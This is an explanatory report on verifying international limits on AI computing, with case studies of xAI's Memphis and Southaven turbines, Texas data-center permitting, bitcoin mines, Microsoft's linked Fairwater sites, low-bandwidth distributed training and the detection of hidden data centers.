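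An observer would have to find all the power that AI sites use and distinguish it from the power used by other large consumers. The Colossus data centers in Memphis show how hard it is to find all the power that AI sites use. Their owner is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in 2026 and now operates as SpaceXAI. A bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, shows how easily an observer could mistake another large consumer for an AI site.

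### Substations at Colossus

The first Colossus site occupies a former factory and has about 200,000 GPUs. The Federation of American Scientists identified three substations around it. In July 2024 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published a satellite image that labeled two of them, an existing 8 MW substation northeast of the building and a planned 150 MW substation to the northwest. The third, to the southeast, was unlabeled but about as large as the northwestern one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

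An announcement by the utility in May 2025 supported this. xAI was then receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW, which the utility expected to supply that autumn through a substation it was building. The inference worked because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation next door. In a country whose utilities publish nothing, an analyst would have to find a comparison elsewhere.

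The utility also said that 8 of the first 150 MW came from the old substation and 142 from the new one. The Federation takes the gap between 142 and 150 as a sign that images can't give exact figures. But since 8 and 142 add up to exactly 150, the 142 could be the new substation's share of an agreed total, and the substation may be able to carry more. A treaty would have to specify whether it limits what the equipment can carry or what the utility has agreed to deliver.

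The planned total of 300 MW falls within the cooling estimate of 200 to 500 MW but is harder to reconcile with the number of chips. If all 200,000 GPUs were H100s, each using 1,454 watts including its share of other equipment, they would need about 290 MW of IT power. With cooling, the site would need roughly 350 to 410 MW at its peak. Some of the chips may be other types, and they may never all run at full power at once. The site also had sources of electricity other than the grid.

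### Thirty-five gas turbines

xAI began installing gas turbines at Colossus shortly after the announcement of the project in June 2024. A turbine can be distinguished from a backup generator in a good image by its round exhaust stack and the air filters next to it. Backup generators look like long pale boxes in rows.

The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that on April 9, 2025, the center obtained aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at the site. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running. Two weeks later the center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 in operation. The software developer Simon Willison gives the number as 33 on his weblog, citing the Guardian's report on the images. The center was campaigning against the turbines, but the mayor accepted its count of 35 in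 his statement.

Ordinary photographs from one flight show how many turbines were present, and thermal images from the other show which ones were hot. Neither gives the output in megawatts, since a turbine running at half power is hot too. Each image also covers only one moment. A foreign government could not charter a plane over a rival's data center, but the Federation thinks satellite images would have been good enough to count the turbines.

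### What the permits allowed

Published accounts disagree about how many turbines xAI was allowed to have, but two give the number as 15. The Federation writes that xAI received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that having 35 was a clear violation. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* also says that 35 was more than double the number xAI had permission to operate.

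The campaign's dated record contradicts this. In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits covering the site, and the department found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it on July 2, 2025. The department confirms in The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* that the turbines had no air permit, and the Tri-State Defender's report on the department's decision also dates the permit to July 2. The figure of 15 in the other accounts probably comes from the application, and in April 2025 xAI had no permit for any of the 35.

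Whether the turbines needed a permit was also disputed. The county treated them as temporary, and Willison quotes a webinar speaker who claimed that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days a year without a permit. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines require permits.

The number of turbines fell in the meantime. Belanger (2025) reported in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* that images showed 24 on site when the county issued the permit. The law center says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after receiving a formal threat of a lawsuit in June. The Federation counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 19, 2025.

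Aerial images established the number of turbines within weeks, but the argument over what the rules allowed lasted more than a year. The dispute over the Soviet silos of 1973 followed the same pattern, and better images would not have shortened either dispute much. A treaty that counted generators would need to define "temporary" or, preferably, have no exemption for temporary equipment.

### Supply, backup and actual draw

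A power limit could apply to a site's *supply capacity*, the most power it can get from the grid and its own generators, with or without the *backup capacity* kept for outages. Or it could apply to *actual draw*, the power the site is using at a given moment. Different records and sensors reveal each of these at Colossus.

| Quantity | Evidence at Colossus | What can show it | What remains uncertain |
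|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply capacity | 150 MW in May 2025, with 300 MW expected by autumn | Utility records and, roughly, the size of substations in satellite images | How much more the equipment could carry |
| On-site supply capacity | 35 turbines in April 2025, 12 in October | Aerial or satellite photographs and air permits | The output of each turbine, unless the observer knows the model |
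| Backup capacity | Rows of smaller generators, and possibly the 15 permitted turbines | The same photographs and permits | Whether the operator uses them only in emergencies |
| Actual draw | More than 30 turbines running on April 24, 2025 | Electricity meters, or thermal images of running equipment | Megawatts, if the observer has only thermal images |

Calling the 15 permitted turbines "backup" reveals little about how xAI will use them. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, described them as a secondary emergency backup power source. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) says the permit lets xAI run them for the foreseeable future. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an operator can use the same turbine for emergency backup or as a regular power source.

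If a treaty left out backup generators, owners would have an incentive to label their main generators as backup. Counting all generators and the grid connection avoids this but overstates the size of ordinary data centers. A site with 300 MW from the grid and enough diesel generators to replace all of it would count as 600 MW, though it might never use more than 300. Cooling equipment can be used to check the power count, since a site with 600 MW of supply but cooling for only 300 MW could not run 600 MW of chips for long.

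### Electricity from across the state line

Much of the power for Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, comes from across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI burns gas to generate it. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that xAI does this because the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule. Epoch AI suggested, in a map entry quoted by 404 Media, that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

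A utility's meters measure only the power that passes through its own lines, so they miss electricity that goes straight from an on-site generator to a data center, which is called *behind the meter* power. *How to Catch a GPU* describes off-grid generation as a relatively easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. Monitoring also depends on cooperation from utilities, which a rival government would be unlikely to get. Gas pipeline records could reveal some on-site generation, but they would be just as hard to obtain.

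However, on-site power generation is harder to hide from cameras than a grid connection. A grid connection may need only a substation and some cables, while a turbine plant has exhaust stacks, a gas supply and a lot of waste heat. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* draws on journalists' thermal drone footage of the Southaven turbines running in late January 2026. An analyst who knows where to look can therefore detect on-site generation more easily than the missing records suggest.

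The published counts have lagged behind construction. An xAI affiliate bought the Southaven site, a former power plant, on July 16, 2025. Turbine installation began on August 1, according to a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The law center says the first public sign that turbines were running came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. In July 2026, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reported the count of 59, which regulators' emails had revealed. Gaffney writes that state regulators had counted 69 by that month. The two figures may refer to different dates or use different definitions.

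Turbines also vary in capacity. The lawsuit alleges that at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW were there in April 2026, or about 18 MW each. Gaffney gives the plant's capacity in July as about 1,775 MW, or about 26 MW for each of the 69 turbines. On these figures, the number of turbines grew 2.6-fold while their total capacity grew 3.6-fold. A limit on the number of turbines would have encouraged xAI to install larger ones, much as SALT I's limit on launchers left room for more warheads.

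Neither total closely matches the data center's estimated demand. At a PUE of 1.4, the estimated 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 would mean a peak of about 1,320 MW for the whole facility. The turbines in the April lawsuit could have supplied well under half of that, and the July plant could have supplied a third more than the estimated peak. The surplus may have been for reliability or future expansion.

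The speed of construction is a greater problem for a ceiling. According to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, xAI trucked 27 turbines into Southaven in late 2025 and ran them on the trailers they arrived on. This gave it nearly 500 MW of capacity within about half a year of buying the land. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that some large conventional turbines now have waiting times of more than five years. An observer who assumed a power plant would take that long would have had far less warning than expected.

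xAI argued in court that the turbines needed no permits because they were mobile. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi rejected the argument and allowed the NAACP's lawsuit to proceed. The omission of mobile launchers from SALT I left a similar gap. A power ceiling should count a generator whether or not it has wheels.

### The Texas pause on grid connections

In August 2026, Texas in effect set a temporary limit on data centers by restricting grid connections. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main grid, which is run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and no more could connect until the audit was complete. According to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), the order covered AI, cloud and cryptocurrency sites of any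 size. Regulators therefore did not have to find out which chips a site would use.

The order appears not to cover sites that generate all their own power. The National Law Review says only that such projects "may not be subject" to it, along with projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. A law firm's note in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) advised developers who needed power quickly to consider alternatives to ERCOT's connection process. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, observes that the projects going ahead tend to have their own power, citing an off-grid Chevron plant for Microsoft.

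Abbott narrowed the gap seven weeks later, on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects, including the air permits that gas generators need. But Kern cites a report by two advocacy groups that within days the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects, although Abbott's press secretary said the agency had approved no permits. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, some construction permits also went through, and the agency eventually shut down its automated filing system and required applications on paper.

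The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on November 16. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX, xAI's parent company, for a $24 billion data center in South Texas. The pause on grid connections was supposed to last until the audit was complete, and the audit was still unfinished on December 3. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), ERCOT planned to finish by December 10 and present its findings a week later. The rules may soon change again, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19 and has promised a moratorium of her own.

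The Texas figures also show that requested power can far exceed power in use, so a treaty that counted connection requests would mostly count plans. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper 2026) reports requests for more than 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, in a state whose record peak demand is 91 GW. The chairman of the state's utility commission has said that much of the requested load will never arrive. Kern notes that developers must now disclose duplicate requests, which suggests that some had asked for the same power in several places.

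A government can get much better information at home than a foreign observer could. By early December, 95 percent of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's survey, which had more than 250 questions. But when ERCOT asked more than 400 projects to let it publish their energy use, water use and locations, only six were willing. ERCOT then asked for each project's county instead of its exact coordinates. A power ceiling that relied on official records would have to require governments to share them with the other parties.

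### A large load without AI chips

Even complete power records would include many sites that have nothing to do with AI. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to SatVu, the image shows which of the site's chillers, transformers and electrical yards were in use. SatVu did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a mine in Rockdale that uses 700 MW and is considered the largest in the country. The image probably dates from 2023, because the satellite failed in December of that year.

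Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses, using specialised chips that cannot train or run AI models. A thermal image does not distinguish the heat of these chips from that of AI chips. If an analyst assumed that all 700 MW at the mine supplied an AI site with B200 chips, they would estimate roughly 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, depending on the PUE. That is more than half of Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2.

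Electricity meters would not help much in identifying data centers, because many other consumers also draw a large, steady load. *How to Catch a GPU* lists cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. Some of these are easy to rule out with ordinary satellite images, since a smelter or paper mill doesn't look much like a data center. A cryptocurrency mine often does, because it is also a building full of computers with cooling and power equipment outside.

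There are enough cryptocurrency mines to matter. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW per site. The combined capacity is nearly two thirds that of the 403 large American data centers that Guidi and colleagues studied.

Some mines have also become AI sites. In June 2024 the mining company Core Scientific announced 12-year contracts to convert existing sites to provide about 200 MW of capacity for the GPUs of CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. Its bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, became one of the conversion sites. The owner of a mine already has the land, the substation and the electricity supply, which can take years to obtain. Much of the remaining work is indoors, though AI servers may need extra cooling equipment that a satellite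 could see.

### Counting the mines or inspecting them

If a power ceiling left out mines, their owners could replace the mining machines with AI chips without the power counting toward the ceiling. At a PUE of 1.4, the 10,275 MW would leave about 7,300 MW for IT equipment. Filled with B200s, the sites could provide nearly 9 million H100e, or about eight times the performance of Colossus 2. The owners could not convert all the sites quickly, and some may be unsuitable, but even a tenth of that capacity would be a serious violation.

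Counting every mine as if it held AI chips would remove this risk. SALT II treated the lookalike silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk the same way. Smelters and paper mills could stay outside the count, since converting one would usually require a new building that satellites could see.

The disadvantage is that a country with many mines would demand a higher ceiling to cover them. If the United States got an extra 10 GW for its mines, it could legally shut them down and use all the extra power for AI, so China or any other party would have to treat that power as potential AI capacity from the start.

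Inspections would allow the parties to leave genuine bitcoin mines out of the count. An inspector would only have to confirm that the racks hold mining machines, and would learn nothing about AI models. Visits would have to be frequent enough to catch a mine's conversion to AI chips before the chips had run for long. SALT I provided for no inspections, and a power ceiling verified the same way, by national technical means alone, would have to count the mines.

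## Network equipment: Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites

A limit on power counts 100 MW in one building the same as 100 MW spread over twenty towns. Spreading chips out hardly matters for running finished models, because a small group of chips can answer a user's question without contacting chips elsewhere. But training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and the network connecting them limits how many can do so.

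Microsoft has published a fair amount about the network at its two Fairwater sites, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked them so that they could train the same model together.

### What the network carries

*Data parallelism* is a common way to split up a training run. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own slice of the training data. For each batch of data, a group calculates a *gradient*, which has one number for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and indicates how to change it. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change before starting the next batch. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer there, explains that one slow step holds up the whole job while the other GPUs sit idle.

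Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate how much data this involves for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it mostly in groups of 128 H100s, and a batch took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each group would have to send

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

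and receive the same amount. This is more than 1,000 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or about a thousand times what a basic Ethernet cable carries.

Fairwater has several levels of connection, each slower than the one before. The first two bandwidths in the table come from Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. The third comes from Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, an interview with Microsoft's chief executive that includes a tour of the Atlanta site.

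| Connection | What it joins | Published bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack | 72 GPUs, through Nvidia's NVLink | 1.8 terabytes per second between GPUs, or 14,400 Gb/s |
| Inside a building | Racks, through Ethernet or InfiniBand switches | 800 Gb/s between GPUs |
| Between neighbouring buildings | The Atlanta building and another under construction nearby | "one petabit", presumably 1,000,000 Gb/s in total |
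| Between states | Georgia and Wisconsin | None given |

A petabit per second would let only 1,250 GPUs at a time communicate with the other building at the full 800 Gb/s. According to Patel, each Fairwater site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Distance also causes delay. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that even tens of metres of extra fibre have a measurable effect, and Microsoft built Fairwater on two storeys partly to shorten the cables. The Georgia and Wisconsin sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*. Light takes more than 5 milliseconds to cover that distance through fibre, so a message and its reply take about 11 milliseconds. That delay is negligible if the sites exchange gradients once per batch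 of several seconds, but much too long for the exchanges that chips in a rack make many times within a batch.

Neither *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* nor Microsoft's more technical account of the link, *Infinite scale* (2025), reports the result of a training run that used both sites. Russinovich said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The Wisconsin site was also unfinished at the time of the announcement, and Microsoft (2026) did not declare its first facility there fully operational until June 2026. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the site at 446,000 H100e and 369 MW of IT power.

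### Counting the network

Satellites can't count network equipment because the switches and optical modules (small plug-in devices that convert electrical signals to light) are indoors. Wccftech quotes Microsoft as saying that the Wisconsin site has enough fibre to circle the planet four times, which would be about 100,000 miles, and all of it is inside the facility. The second storey is visible from outside, but it is at most a sign that the owner wanted short cables.

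Fibre between sites runs mostly underground. Satellite images might show a new trench, but there may not be one, because Microsoft built its long-distance network partly from cables it had acquired years earlier. The network's length is also unclear. *Infinite scale* describes over 120,000 miles of new fibre delivered in a year, while *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives 120,000 miles for the dedicated network, including the repurposed cables.

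Supplier records could show how many switches and optical modules a company had bought. An order for a site like Atlanta would stand out, since a Microsoft executive told Patel that the building holds almost as many network optics as all of the company's cloud data centers did two and a half years earlier. But the records would be a poor guide to the number of AI chips. Microsoft chose commodity Ethernet hardware for Atlanta, so an order for switches doesn't show whether they will connect AI chips or ordinary servers.

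The amount of equipment per chip also depends on the network's design. If every chip can communicate at full speed, each layer of switches adds about as many links as the chips themselves have. The Atlanta network has two layers, and a three-layer network would need about 50 percent more links for the same number of chips. A treaty that capped links or optical modules would therefore reward better network design, just as a cap on power rewards more efficient chips.

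Customs data would reveal less than supplier records. Customs data cover only equipment that crosses a border, so they would show little about a country that makes its own switches. Their categories also tend to group data center switches with equipment for offices and telephone companies. A sudden rise in imports might still justify asking the other government about it.

Inspectors could trace the cables to establish which chips can work together. They could also count the racks and multiply by 72 to get the number of chips, so they would not need to estimate it from the network equipment. Companies may resist even a rack count. During the Atlanta tour, Microsoft declined to say how many racks each section of the building would hold or how many sections there were.

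### One large cluster or many small ones

A ceiling on the total number of chips counts 100,000 chips in one cluster the same as 100 clusters of 1,000. With conventional training methods, only the large cluster could train a very large model quickly. Governments that worry mainly about the largest models might therefore prefer to limit the size of each cluster and exempt small sites, which would also spare inspectors many visits.

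Clusters are hard to define. Epoch AI's distance rule counts Microsoft's Georgia and Wisconsin sites as two data centers, but Microsoft calls them parts of a "virtual supercomputer". If a treaty defined clusters by distance, an owner could stay under the limit by building sites farther apart. Inspectors would have to check the network links if the treaty used those instead.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a large training run might be split across several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each. A state that had agreed not to conduct large runs would have a strong reason to try this, even if it made training somewhat less efficient. They therefore suggest that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

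### Training across distant sites

The best-known method for weakly connected sites is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange:

change at one site = parameters at the last exchange − parameters now

The sites average these changes, and a second algorithm uses the average to update the shared model. If they exchange changes every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data. In a later version, the sites divide the model into fragments and exchange them in turn instead of all at once.

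Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, also remove the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program combines the fragments from whichever sites have reported, while the others continue training. The Google researchers trained conventional models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters this way, and found that the method matched ordinary training at each size with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on one set of text tests, compared with 70.1 after ordinary training, and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 58.7.

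The most relevant result for a treaty comes from Google DeepMind (2026), which trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The connections between regions carried only 2 to 5 Gb/s, which the company says existing internet links between data centers can more or less provide. It also reports that models trained with this method in real-world experiments matched conventionally trained ones on benchmarks. Such a training run would have required no new cable trench that a satellite could detect, and perhaps no unusual equipment order.

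Douillard and colleagues also tested two arrangements that would complicate inspections. In one, they added chips to a 2-billion-parameter run only part of the time, to imitate capacity that is free at night. Temporarily quadrupling the chips cut training time to 62 percent of the original, compared with 80 percent with ordinary training. In the other, they combined two generations of Google chips, and the slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest. Test results stayed close to those of a run in which every group waited for the slowest. An inspector might therefore visit a small site with old chips in the daytime and not know that it joined a larger run each night.

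The largest reported efficiency gains come from simulations of hardware failure. With 1.2 million simulated chips, the new method spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training. The experiments on real hardware used only thousands of chips, so it is too early to conclude that a million scattered chips would work this well.

Other groups report similar progress. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters on weakly connected clusters, and claims a 357-fold increase in training speed with negligible loss. The comparison is presumably with another method over the same slow links, since scattered chips would be unlikely to beat a well-connected cluster by so much. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that methods like DiLoCo become more effective as models grow and, in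 some settings, outperform ordinary training.

According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), however, researchers have mostly tested how well these models predict text, and less often how they perform after fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for particular uses. Douillard and colleagues say their method doesn't hinder such training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* notes that DiLoCo's exchanges still need a lot of bandwidth when they happen, and that slow or failing participants can disrupt them.

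The well-documented results also involve fairly small models. Microsoft measures the largest training jobs in trillions of parameters, over 80 times the size of Google's 12-billion-parameter model. If bandwidth needs rose in proportion, a trillion-parameter model would need roughly 170 to 420 Gb/s between regions. This estimate is crude because the requirement also depends on how long each step takes and how often the sites exchange changes. Still, even the high end is less than the 800 Gb/s that Microsoft provides between two GPUs in the same building.

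A limit on cluster size alone therefore looks weak. A state could already split a training run for a model of around 12 billion parameters across four regions with little apparent loss, and a treaty that assumed this would never work for larger models would be unwise. A ceiling on total chips is more robust, because distributing a run adds no computing performance. Negotiators who still wanted to limit clusters would have to restrict the connections between them.

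### Limiting bandwidth between chips

Scher and Thiergart propose doing this with the network equipment. They would divide a data center into pods of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection outside it. The pods could still run models for users, because text takes far less data than gradients. In their example, a pod reading users' text at full speed needs about 85 kilobytes per second, while conventional training needs 131 gigabytes per second, about 1.5 million times as much.

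Distributed training narrows this gap. They assume that a cheater could compress the data 100-fold and exchange it 100 times less often, so the training run would need about 13 megabytes per second. To slow even this run about 100-fold, they suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction. They call the numbers illustrative. The 100-fold compression comes from experiments on fine-tuning, so it may not carry over to training from scratch.

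The limit is thousands of times lower than the bandwidth of Google's links between regions, but it would restrict large models much more than small ones. With 100-fold compression, a pod would need about 18 hours to send an update for a 405-billion-parameter model, but only about half an hour for a 12-billion-parameter model. Half an hour might be tolerable for a method that exchanges updates rarely. Anyone setting a bandwidth limit therefore has to specify the size of model it is meant to prevent.

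Cheaters might also divide the model instead of the data, with each pod holding a few layers and passing its results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that under their limit, 128 such pods could process 12.5 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or 1,250 with heavy compression. Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million per second.

Loading the Llama model into a pod over the slow connection would take about 75 days, so the proposal includes a physical switch that restores full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A pod could also use that window to send out a complete update, which would take about 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s. But it would have run nearly 28,000 training steps since the last exchange, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went no higher than 500 steps between exchanges. Letting the fast connection carry data only into the pod would remove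 this risk.

Enforcing the limit would require a lot of physical access:

- Inspectors would make regular visits at random times, and cameras would watch the switches and cables between visits.
- Someone would have to monitor the supply chain, so that an approved slow cable was not secretly a fast one.
- Each pod might need an enclosure that blocks radio signals. An earlier experiment trained a small model over links of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone.

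In return, the inspectors would not need to see the model, its training data or its code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have the equipment ready in under two years. The network taps that Baker and colleagues describe would reveal more, because they would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against what the owner had declared. States would have to trust the taps with far more sensitive information, and the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

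A bandwidth limit would also become less effective if training methods changed. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer might spend most of its computing on generating artificial training data, which pods can do separately. Microsoft already lists generating such data among Fairwater's intended uses. Pods that produce images or video would need more bandwidth than pods that produce text, so they would need an exemption or extra supervision.

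The owner could also reverse the limit by replacing the slow connections with fast ones. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this, since governments could relax the limit if large training runs became safe. But the chips, power and cooling would already be in place, so a state that left the agreement could rebuild a large cluster much faster than it could build a new data center. Satellite images would probably not reveal the work.

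## Hidden sites and stored chips

Inspectors can check a data center's racks and cables, and analysts can count its cooling towers, only if they know where it is. Companies, utilities or journalists had revealed nearly all the sites described so far before anyone tried to measure them. A government that wanted to exceed a chip ceiling would announce nothing, and it could build in an unlikely place, or buy chips and leave them in a warehouse until it needed them.

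### A program that looks for data centers

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a *classifier*, a program that labels buildings in satellite images as data centers or not. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to establish how well the method works on small data centers. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centers would miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

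The perfect score above 10 MW means more if the test covered many sites, but *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't give the number. At 95 percent confidence, finding 10 out of 10 sites would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 percent, and finding 50 out of 50 with a rate as low as 94 percent. Clymer could also score the program only on sites whose locations were already known.

A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If the program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 buildings. By comparison, *Compute at Scale* estimated that the whole world had at most 1,325 data centers of 10 MW or more. Satellite images are therefore best used as a first filter, with other evidence to narrow the list.

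### What gives a site away at each size

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten for the Existential Risk Observatory, uses Clymer's result in a broader analysis of four sizes of site. It assumes about 1 kW per H100e, so the largest site, with 100,000 H100e, would need about 100 MW and would normally have all the outdoor equipment that analysts look for. The table shows how these signs fade at the three smaller sizes.

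| Size | Power | Outdoor cooling equipment | Other places with a similar steady power demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospital or university campuses |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning condensers | Many of the millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States |

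Data center designs stop including cooling towers as capacity falls from 10,000 to 1,000 H100e. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW use air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad. At 100 H100e, the whole data center fits in a 12-metre container, and its condensers look like those of any other air-conditioned building. Packaged air-conditioning units of this kind serve 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

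Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. But their cameras show only the outside, and a government can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records can distinguish a data center's steady load from that of an office block, which uses much less power at night, but not from that of a warehouse full of freezers. The number of candidate sites also rises quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, which doesn't include other businesses such as freezer warehouses.

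Two further methods depend on signals that an owner can suppress. An intelligence agency could intercept a site's network traffic, but the chips exchange gradients over cables inside the building. External traffic, such as downloads of training data, is modest and intermittent, and the owner can disconnect the training network entirely. Ground sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions and the vibration of fans and compressors, even from an underground site. But someone has to place the sensors near a building already under suspicion, and padding under the machines can muffle the vibration.

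Some proposed agreements would set their limits well below the smallest cluster a satellite could find, and the gap will widen as chips do more computation per watt. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster of at least 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. A plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 5,000 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit numbers. Two of the eight include no method for finding hidden sites.

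### Sites that someone wants to hide

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that little evidence supports these numbers. The 10,000 H100e limit for unconcealed sites comes from Clymer's analysis alone, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. They also say they have not investigated concealment enough, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public study reflects.

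The lower end of the range may be easier to hide than the figures suggest, because an owner could put the chips in a corner of a large building, where a cooling tower would not look unusual. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones.

Searching in several ways at once helps if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose satellite images and power records each have an even chance of revealing a site. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is

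1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75 percent

A careful owner would look for a design that defeats both, such as an underground hall with its own generators. The combined chance of detection would then be lower than the formula suggests.

A ceiling on a country's total number of chips also requires a different search from a limit on large clusters, because chips at small sites count toward the total. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a single site of a given size would escape notice. A government could hide 100,000 H100e in a hundred sites of 1,000 each, none of which would look unusual from above. Each site could serve users on its own. If the sites trained a model together, the traffic between them might reveal them, though Google DeepMind's experiment suggests that ordinary internet links could carry it.

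Spreading the chips across many small sites would increase the risk of a leak. A small site employs few people and leaves few documents, but a hundred such sites would each need deliveries, electricians and repairs. Whistleblowers and other human sources would probably be more useful than satellites for detecting them.

### How much analysts have found so far

Researchers using public sources have located a fast-growing share of the world's AI chips. 404 Media quotes an estimate that the sites on Epoch AI's map held 15 percent of the AI computing performance that manufacturers had delivered worldwide as of November 2025, a figure that comes from Epoch AI itself. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent.

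The increase is slightly smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a share of chips delivered and the second is a share of chips deployed. If a fifth of delivered chips had not yet been installed in 2025, 15 percent of deliveries would equal about 19 percent of deployed chips, and coverage would have grown 2.4-fold instead of threefold.

Most of the increase probably came from Epoch AI deliberately expanding its search, since data center owners are unlikely to have become so much less secretive in a year. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases, and it prioritizes the largest. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, even when their locations are publicly known. Some discoveries were accidental. While looking for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data center, Epoch AI's researchers came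 across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same area.

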